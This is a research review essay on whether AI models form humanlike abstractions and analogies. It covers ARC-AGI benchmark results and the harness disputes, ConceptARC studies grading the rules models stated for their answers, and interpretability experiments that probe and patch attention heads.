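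Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers should not help. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but requires longer reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The foundation tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 untrained people and calls it 100% solvable by humans, but this does not mean that each person solves every puzzle. People solve a randomly chosen ARC-AGI-2 puzzle 66% of the time, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

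The 2020 and 2024 scores below come from a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. The 2025 score comes from the foundation's review of that year, ARC Prize (2025), and later scores come from ARC Prize's running list, *Results*.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, within the $10,000 cost limit | 75.7% | – |
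| December 2024 | o3, with 172 times the computing power | 87.5% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

In 2023 Mitchell doubted that GPT-type models would soon master ARC. GPT-4o's results supported her view, but OpenAI's o3 scored above 75% before the end of 2024. Whether that result proves her wrong depends on whether o3 counts as a GPT-type model. It was a reasoning model, and Chollet said that it could adapt to new tasks in a way no GPT model had. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they could not reason before answering. So the critics of 2022 and 2023 had a point about pretraining on its own, but it does not extend to the reasoning models that followed.

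Some of the rise probably came from training on similar puzzles. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, repeating the process until it has millions. The foundation thinks something like this happened with both grid tests, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's usual colour codes in its reasoning, 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* similarly describes laboratories tuning their systems to ARC's logic.

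A model that has practised on invented puzzles still has to find the rule of a puzzle it hasn't seen, so this practice differs from memorising answers. But it means the test requires less generalisation than intended. A model can also produce a correct grid by using a rule the designer did not intend, and other researchers have tested for this separately.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games. The public can play 25 of them. The foundation tests commercial models on another 55, called the semi-private set, and reserves the remaining 55 for its contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the grids.

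A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, has up to five keys, and can also undo a move or click on a square. The game waits for each move, so reaction speed doesn't matter. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. The instructions for a model say only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

In a game code-named cd82, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover what the keys do, guess that the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner, and work out that the bucket must face the right way before it goes into the paint. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. The designers ran programs that pressed keys at random to check that random play would almost never complete a level after the tutorial.

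### How the games score machines against people

The foundation brought members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco to set a human standard. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, with one attempt per person at each game. They received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished.

A machine's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes (*a*) compared with the human baseline (*h*):

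level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions. A machine that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The paper's example is a machine that takes 100 and scores 1%. In an official test that machine would score 0%, because the foundation stops a model at five times the human baseline to limit costs.

A machine that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, which helps to make up for slower levels, but the score for a game is capped at 100%. (The published formula would allow 132%, because it squares the 115%, but the accompanying text gives 115% as the maximum.) Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels carry 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the score, so a machine that matches people on the first three and fails the fourth gets 40%. A player who finished only the tutorial of a six-level game, at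 the human pace, would get nearly 5%, so a model that averages below 1% has barely started.

The foundation's descriptions of the human baseline differ because it changed the rule soon after the launch. On 25 March 2026 the baseline was the second-best player. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* replaced this with the median player on each level, because one person's lucky early choice could set the old baseline. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. The 20 April version of the paper calls the new baseline the "upper-median", which is the third-best of four or five finishers, and the foundation's September post on GPT-6 calls it the median. The change added only about half a percentage point to scores, and every score after the launch uses the new rule.

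The median includes only people who finished the level, who on hard levels are the better players, so it is a tougher standard than it sounds. "Solvable by humans" means that at least two people finished each game. All ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 public games, the foundation's figures add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimated from the play logs that the average tester would score 48% on these games, so a machine that scores 100% has done much better than an ordinary person.

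The score also doesn't count time spent thinking between moves. A model can reason at length, whereas people had to stop after 30 minutes at most. People knew they would be paid for finishing, but they earned nothing extra for using few moves, so some may have used more than they needed.

### From under 1% to 100%

A model's score depends on the harness, the software that controls the model's input, memory and available actions during a test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises older parts of a long conversation.

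| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% (harness not labelled) | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% (harness not labelled) |
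| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These are scores on the semi-private games. The November scores with the Standard harness, and both scores for Gemini, are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports Opus 5's score at the "high" reasoning setting. That score dates from before the foundation began publishing two results. The 97.72% for Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter score, because the foundation's list gives adapter scores for the OpenAI and Google models.

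Even with the Standard harness alone, the best score went from 0.5% to 81.2% in under eight months.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, examines 160 replays to find out why two leading models still scored below half a percent. ARC Prize staff wrote out a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. A person then checked the findings.

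Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by the fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by the sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%.

The models also drew bad analogies. They mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban and wasted moves testing those games' rules. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks. People make a similar mistake when they pick a source because it looks similar, as in Trench and Minervino's experiment with films. So the models were comparing concepts, but they matched appearances and then acted as if the relations matched too.

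Completing a level could also reinforce a model's mistaken theory of the game. In ka59, the player has to push shapes into matching outlines. Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the false theory that a click teleported its character, because the level was forgiving enough for this to work. On the second level, it kept the same theory, clicked on each target to "fill" it, and never recovered.

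Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 produced more theories, sometimes including the right one, but did not commit to any. In ar25, where the pieces move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect and then went back to suggesting that the game might be Tetris or Tower of Hanoi.

GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official runs, so the analysis of that model relies on separate runs in which it was asked to explain itself. The harness may also have caused some of the failures, because a model that loses all its earlier reasoning will struggle to combine two discoveries or stick to a theory.

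### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 2 September 2026, four months after that analysis. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, the model scored 62.7% at the maximum level and 17.5% at "low" but, oddly, 35.2% with reasoning set to "none". With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six levels, with the top score at the "high" setting.

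Astra scored 98.6% in the adapter run at maximum effort. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines, because even a machine that solved a game might need to explore more. It now reports that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

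Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Astra's notes are the most interesting evidence about abstraction. While playing, it invented a shorthand for its plans and the state of the game. In s5i5, a game with parts that grow, shrink and rotate, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Here 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms, and the other numbers are the lengths they should reach. Another note, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", records where to click to shorten one part, rotate the mechanism or lengthen another part. In wa30 it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction it faces.

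Such notes are abstractions in the sense used here, because they keep the few facts that matter for the next moves and drop most of the 4,096 squares on the screen. They also bear on a 1992 complaint by Chalmers, French and Hofstadter that people had already chosen what a program like the Structure-Mapping Engine should represent. Astra started from a grid of colour codes, and nobody told it which squares formed an object or which properties to record. Its descriptions were good enough to plan with, while Opus 4.7 had seen the right effects in cd82 but drew no conclusions from them.

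The foundation had seen similar notes from other models but considered Astra's unusually precise and dense. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July and worked out equations for reflections by itself.

The foundation also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no computer or notepad, so these runs show what the model can do with tools but are not a fair comparison with people.

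### Which score counts

The dispute about harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised the official harness for deleting a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and short notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material instead, as OpenAI's products do. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

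The foundation used the same simple harness for every company so that differences in score should come from the models, and to exclude software that contains somebody's strategy for the games. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness for Opus 4.6 using three public games. On a version of another game, tr87, it raised the score from 0% to 97.1%, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported about 99% on the public games with the existing models Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Their harness has the model follow a sensible scientific method that people supplied, in which it writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan.

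Preserving a model's reasoning is different, because it gives the model no ideas about the games. Chollet accepted this distinction in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but found it acceptable as long as they report the settings and the cost. Since September the foundation has published both kinds of result.

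Many comparisons in the press mixed scores with and without the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that the most widely shared one compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. The Decoder mixed game sets instead, comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the easier public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones.

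Constantin also notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. This result doesn't support the headline, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with nearly the same settings, and on easier games. The improvement from 38.3% to 99.9% must have come mostly from the model.

The adapter score is better for comparing machines with people, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago and nobody would erase those thoughts to test them. The foundation replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. That may be true, but such a test measures note-taking as well as learning, and the human testers did not have to pass it.

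The Standard harness is more useful for comparing companies, although identical software may still favour models that were trained to work in that way. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the Standard harness but trails it with the adapter. The choice of harness matters less for the claim that progress has stalled, since scores rose steeply with both. Even with the Standard harness, both models score well above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average person on easier games.

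### Models that remained far behind

Many models had not caught up by the autumn. In October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89.0%, 57.5% and 0.42% on the same three tests. Open weights were not the cause, because small proprietary models also did badly on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 2.82% in October.

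These results suggest that skill at the grid puzzles transfers poorly to the games. Practice on artificial puzzles could explain this, as could the games' greater demands on memory and exploration. The foundation's list does not label the harness for these runs, so the possible causes are hard to separate.

A contest entry shows how much an open-weight model can gain from better software and training. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a single graphics processor without internet access. The system tested ideas about a game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable programs to files. Its best entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. By the foundation's reasoning, this is weak evidence of general intelligence because people designed the system for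 these games. But the result suggests that open-weight models can learn to score higher than DeepSeek's 5.81%.

### What the makers say a perfect score proves

Before any model came close, the foundation said that an AI would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human action efficiency on private games it had not seen before. GPT-6.2 Astra, using the adapter, has now matched that efficiency on the semi-private set. The foundation calls GPT-6 Astra's earlier result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and agrees that the model met the test's main demands, which were to build a working theory of an unfamiliar world and reach a goal that nobody had explained.

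It denies that this shows AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games are small, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end, whereas much of what people learn to do has none of these features.

The games are also weak evidence about far analogy. Their designers deliberately left out the knowledge of the world, such as how ice melts or planets orbit, that connects one subject with another, and the older models did worse when they compared the games with anything else. The private games differ from the public ones, but a company could still have trained a model on thousands of invented games of the same general kind. The foundation says it will try to discount gains from such training, but outsiders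 cannot inspect the training data of GPT-6 or Claude to see whether it happened.

The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. Faisal reports that the test will measure what the organisers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require coming up with a new idea rather than applying a known one.

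## Whether correct answers rest on the intended concepts

GPT-6.2 scores above 95% on both sets of ARC grid puzzles, but those scores depend only on the finished grids. A solver can draw the right grid by following a rule unrelated to the concept the designer intended. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does on a test, from competence, which is the ability the test is meant to measure. A student can perform well without being competent by memorising the answer key, and one who understands the subject may still do badly because they forgot their glasses.

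To look for the competence behind models' answers, some researchers ask a model to state the rule it used, while others examine or alter the numbers inside it as it works.

### The rules behind ConceptARC answers

In 2023, Mitchell and two colleagues published ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the ARC format that they meant to be easy for people. It has 30 puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to return a grid and a rule in words. For comparison, the researchers had answers and rules from online participants in the 2023 study. The figures here come from the paper's October 2026 version.

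The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the designer's concept, an unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule does not fit the examples. One researcher classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed any disagreements. To check the method, four of them separately classified the same 192 rules. Pairs of graders agreed 84.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for a task that depends on judgment, but a difference of a few points between two solvers could come from the grading.

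In one puzzle, the intended rule is to "remove the top object and the bottom object only," as one participant wrote. Gemini, which received the grid as rows of digits, proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits every example by coincidence, so the graders called it unintended. The colour numbers are arbitrary, and renumbering them could change which shapes the rule removes. Gemini gave the wrong grid on the test.

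An unintended rule can also produce the correct answer. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead looked for the colours that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-lowest number, which was the right colour.

A model might make up its stated rule after producing the grid. Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed from the stated rule in more than 90% of cases for every model, including 98.1% for o3 working from digits. This makes the rules reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, although a model could still find a grid in some other way and then describe it accurately. The rules also vary between runs, so the results describe tendencies rather than fixed strategies. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only a little over half of the cases,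 although the overall percentages hardly changed.

### How often the rule was the intended one

The table covers only answers with a correct grid, because the 2023 study did not record people's rules for incorrect grids. The models received the grids as digits, while people saw them as pictures. The models also used medium reasoning effort and could run Python code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
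|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. More reasoning didn't clearly reduce o3's share, which without Python was 27.7% at low effort and 31.6% at medium effort.

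The human figure is uncertain because the graders could not classify almost a fifth of people's rules, some of which were unclear or did not really answer the question. The figure is 7.3% if all of those people had the intended concept in mind and 26.1% if none did. If they were like the people whose rules could be classified, it is about 9%, which seems the most reasonable guess because a careless description is poor evidence of a bad rule. Even 26.1% is slightly below o3's 27.2%, but o3's figure comes from 363 grids and could be off by four or five points through chance alone. Claude's 18.6% is well inside the possible human range. People therefore probably relied on the intended concepts more often than o3 and Gemini did, but the size of the difference is unknown, and for Claude there may be none.

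### Pictures instead of digits

The models' scores fell sharply when they had to work from pictures, as people did. The next table counts intended rules across all 480 puzzles, whether or not the grid was correct. For puzzles given as digits, the intended-rule figures combine the shares that Beger and colleagues report for correct and incorrect grids.

| Model | Digits: correct grid | Digits: intended rule | Pictures: correct grid | Pictures: intended rule |
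|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

With pictures, every model found the intended rule more often than it drew the correct grid. When the input changed from digits to pictures, o3's accuracy fell by 46 points, but its rate of finding the intended rule fell by only 17. Much of the trouble was with visual perception. The models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours, and the graders found such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Letting o3 process the image with Python code raised its accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2%.

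Accuracy also gives a misleading ranking of the models. When the grids were given as digits, o3's accuracy was 20 percentage points higher than Claude's, but the two found the intended rule equally often. Claude was more likely to find the rule and then make a mistake in the grid or return it in the wrong format.

The same measure reveals little about people. They gave an intended rule and a correct grid for 54% of the puzzles, but nobody recorded the rules of those who got the grid wrong, some of whom surely found the intended rule.

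### When an unfamiliar rule is a sound one

A model's rule may be an abstraction even if a person would choose a different one. Hofstadter's letter-string puzzles have several defensible answers, and the examples in a grid puzzle never logically rule out every alternative. Beger and colleagues do not call unintended rules wrong, and they say that unhumanlike reasoning may be just what scientists want when they search for patterns in proteins. But they worry that a system that does not share people's concepts will be harder to work with and will generalise in unexpected ways.

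A fair test of a rule is whether it still works when irrelevant details change. The puzzles test this roughly, because the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Based on the published percentages, o3 drew the correct grid for about 264 of the 275 puzzles where it stated the intended rule (96%), but for only 76 of the 137 where it stated an unintended one (55%). The comparison is partly circular, because the designer's concept also determines which grid is correct. Still, many of the unintended rules clearly fit the examples by luck.

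Others are harder to dismiss. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta square black if it touches a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. Calling a place "outside" if you can get from it to the edge without crossing a wall is a good definition, and arguably more precise than the one most people would give. But Gemini's rule applies to single squares rather than whole objects, so a solid magenta block three squares wide outside the wall would turn black around its border and stay magenta in its centre.

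Claude used a worse rule to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. A partly covered shape does tend to fill less of its rectangle, but a thin cross also fills little of its rectangle, even when it lies on top of the pile. The models used unintended rules most often on puzzles about such piles. When they worked from digits and found a rule that fit the examples, the rule was unintended 71% of the time.

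The digits may have encouraged some shortcuts. People never saw colour numbers, so they could not sort by them, and nobody has tested whether they would if they had to work from digits. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing other researchers' use of high scores on these same digits as evidence of humanlike abstraction. The reply is fair, but it does not show that training fails to produce abstraction, and all three models stated the intended concept for about half of the puzzles or more.

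They did not grade rules from any model newer than these three, which date from 2025, but they ran a small test on GPT-5.2, replacing each digit in the public ARC puzzles with a symbol such as "?" or "&". Over two runs, its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%, and on ARC-AGI-2 from about 23% to 17% and 13%. They take this as a sign that the model relied too heavily on the standard digits after training on ARC puzzles. Part of the drop may also occur because the model reads rows of punctuation less reliably. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a notation that was probably new to it.

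### Reading and altering internal states

A stated rule is still something the model wrote. Other researchers go around the model's words and study its internal states directly.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called a vector. It then revises the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that copy information from one token's position to another's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a research review, describes a well-understood kind called an induction head. After the sequence A B C A B, an induction head finds what followed the earlier B and so helps the model predict C.

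In probing, researchers record the vectors as a model processes text and train a simple classifier to extract some fact from them. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain the fact, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene. In ablation, they disable a head and see whether the answer changes. In patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy a head's output from one run into the other. If the answer changes as they predicted, the head was carrying the information they suspected.

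### Analogies that models encode but do not express

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared probing small Llama 3 models with asking them directly, on two tasks. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that every true match ranked above every false one. The first task was to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "health might be wounded" and "life might die". A probe scored 0.93, while the same kind of model scored 0.18 when asked. The researchers conclude that the models contain knowledge they fail to use.

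That conclusion is doubtful, because parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, better than the probe. The vectors came from whole sermons and may have carried information about position. The researchers shuffled the phrases before asking the models about them to remove that clue, so the probe and the question did not test the same thing.

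The other task, which is closer to analogy, is to find stories that illustrate the same proverb. The stories come from the ARN collection, which Khojasteh and colleagues also used. Probing and asking both gave about 0.35. When asked to score the stories, the small models ranked the better match above the worse one about half the time, no better than guessing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.82. So the small models showed no sign of hidden knowledge about analogous stories, and the large ones could express their knowledge in their answers.

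Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of a gap in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, where they intervened on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their problems have the form "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to …". They kept a problem only if the model knew who wrote both books and could not guess the answer without the first pair, so an error could not come from ignorance of the books.

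When a model answered correctly, its vectors for "Jane Austen" and "*1984*" contained the relation "author of". When it failed, they still contained facts about the writer and the book but often lacked the relation. Lee and colleagues first replaced the opening pair with one from a problem the model had solved, which corrected 32% to 38% of the errors. For the remaining errors, they copied the vector for the second item, here "Jane Austen", to the position of the word "as". This corrected another 26% to 38%. The relation was already in the model but had not reached the position where it was needed.

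Lee and colleagues report the second repair for the combination of layers that worked best, so the true effect is probably smaller. They contrast the result with people, who mostly struggle to find the relation but have little difficulty applying it.

They also looked at pairs of short stories. A probe of the middle layers of a 14-billion-parameter model could tell an analogous story from one with similar wording 83% of the time. When the model chose correctly, the words of the two stories tended to pair off one to one, for example "water" with "air" and "house" with "lungs". This resembles the matching that Gentner's theory requires, although nobody programmed it into the model. But Khojasteh and colleagues found that grammar sometimes reveals the answer in these 360 stories, so the probe may have detected some grammar as well.

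### A learned substitute for symbols

Marcus argued in 2022 that deep learning lacked symbols, and Mitchell said in 2023 that nobody knew how to give neural networks something like them. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that a network developed a substitute for symbols through training alone. Webb, who had led the letter-string studies, was a co-author.

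In one experiment, Llama3-70B received two complete groups of three random words and an unfinished third group. In some problems the groups followed the pattern ABA ("cat dog cat"), and in others ABB ("dog cat cat"). The model had to supply the last word, and it was right 95% of the time. Because the words are random, knowing which words usually go together does not help. Psychologists have used the same patterns to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules.

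Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages:

1. Heads in the early layers compare the words within a group and label each one by its role, A or B.
2. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of roles, and so predict whether the missing word is an A or a B.
3. Heads in the late layers look up which word has that role in the unfinished group.

To test the first stage, the researchers used patching, which copies a head's output from one run of the model to another. Both "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat" end in "cat", but that last word has role A in the first group and role B in the second. If a head's output encodes only the word, patching it should change nothing. If it encodes the role, the model should switch to the other pattern. The model did switch, and the heads responsible were a small minority, in the layers where the researchers expected them. Ablation,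 which disables heads, gave a matching result. Disabling the most important heads quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, but disabling less important heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost every head was gone.

The task is very simple, and Yang and colleagues ran each intervention on only 20 prompts, choosing at least some of them because the model answered them correctly. They also found that the role labels kept some information about the particular words, so the model's variables are not perfectly abstract. They suggest this may explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

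The result counts against the view that engineers must build symbols into a network by hand, but it supports the view that abstract reasoning needs something like symbols, wherever they come from.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give a reason to doubt how abstract such mechanisms are. They studied seven relations between words, such as opposite and cause, in four models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. They used patching to find the attention heads that drive the model's answers, and compared vectors to find the heads whose output stays similar for one relation whatever the format. The top 20 heads of each kind had at most four in common in any model, and none in Llama 3.1 70B.

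In one example, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". Without intervention, the model was more likely to continue with a French translation. They then added a vector for "opposite", taken from one group of heads or the other, and measured which continuation gained the most probability.

| Format the vector came from | Heads that drive answers | Heads that are stable across formats |
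|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French questions | start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The attention heads that drove the model's answers stored the relation together with the format. The other heads stored something much closer to the concept of an opposite, but they generally had less influence on the answers.

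This bears on the work of Yang and colleagues, who found that the heads in their second stage were largely the same ones that drive answers in tests of this kind. They did not vary the format of their problems, so the heads they identified may also depend on it. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) similarly notes that an intervention can reliably change a model's behaviour without showing that the representation behind it stays the same when the format changes. Still, tasks with random words and roles differ from tasks with opposites and causes, and nobody has yet run the combined experiment.

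### Objects and relations in newer models

In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues used a test from child psychology to look for a similar mechanism in models that can read images. The model sees two pictures with the same made-up name, each showing, for example, a small shape, a large one and another small one. It must then choose which of two new pictures also has that name. One repeats the pattern with new shapes, while the other reuses the old shapes but breaks the pattern. Neither answer is wrong, but young children tend to match the objects, while adults tend to match the relation.

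GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relation every time. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose it 32% and 43% of the time. Those rates rose to 83% and 100% when the researchers told the models to think step by step. GPT-5.4 chose a harder relation, equality of number, 82.5% of the time.

The researchers could examine only open models, with up to 38 billion parameters. In the Qwen3.5 models that tended to choose the relation, the early layers grouped the pictures by their objects and the later layers regrouped them by their pattern. The smallest Qwen3.5 model did not regroup them, and its choices were no better than chance. In Gemma-4-26B, the researchers used patching to identify one attention head that favoured the relation and another that favoured the objects. Disabling the three strongest relation heads reduced the model's direct answers to chance.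 In that model and a larger one from the same family, disabling these heads also hurt accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 more than disabling three random heads, so the models use them outside this test too.

When Gemma-4-26B wrote out its reasoning before answering, it chose the relation 100% of the time even with those three heads disabled. It reached the same answer through its written reasoning instead. The strongest current models nearly always reason in writing, so we may learn little about how they solve hard problems by studying the mechanisms behind direct answers.

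### Resemblance as a mechanism in small transformers

These studies examine the inner workings of an already trained model, while two others train tiny transformers from scratch to find out how analogy can arise.

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, ask whether a model will infer that finches are birds after learning three statements: pikas have feathers, finches have feathers and pikas are birds. (Real pikas are mammals, but the example only tests whether the model transfers the property.) They prove that, in a simplified transformer, training on all three statements together makes the vectors for "pika" and "finch" point in almost the same direction, so whatever the model learns about one automatically applies to the other.

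Whether the model infers that finches are birds depends on the order in which it learns the facts. It makes the inference if it first learns that finches and pikas have feathers and then that pikas are birds. If it first learns that finches have feathers and that pikas are birds, and only then that pikas have feathers, it fits all the facts but never makes the inference, because the vectors for the two animals stay unrelated. The researchers saw the same pattern when they further trained existing models on everyday facts about things like chairs and sofas. Qwen-3-8B made the inference 84% of the time when it learned the facts together, 75% when the shared features came first and 34% when the fact linking the two things came last. This model matches the theory less closely, since its vectors showed the expected pattern only after the researchers narrowed the comparison to the most active fifth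 of certain units.

This explains how a model might guess that similar things share further properties, but that is a limited kind of analogy. Having feathers is an attribute, and Gentner's theory says people discard attributes when they draw analogies. The mechanism also cannot tell relevant resemblances from irrelevant ones, which was Fodor's original worry.

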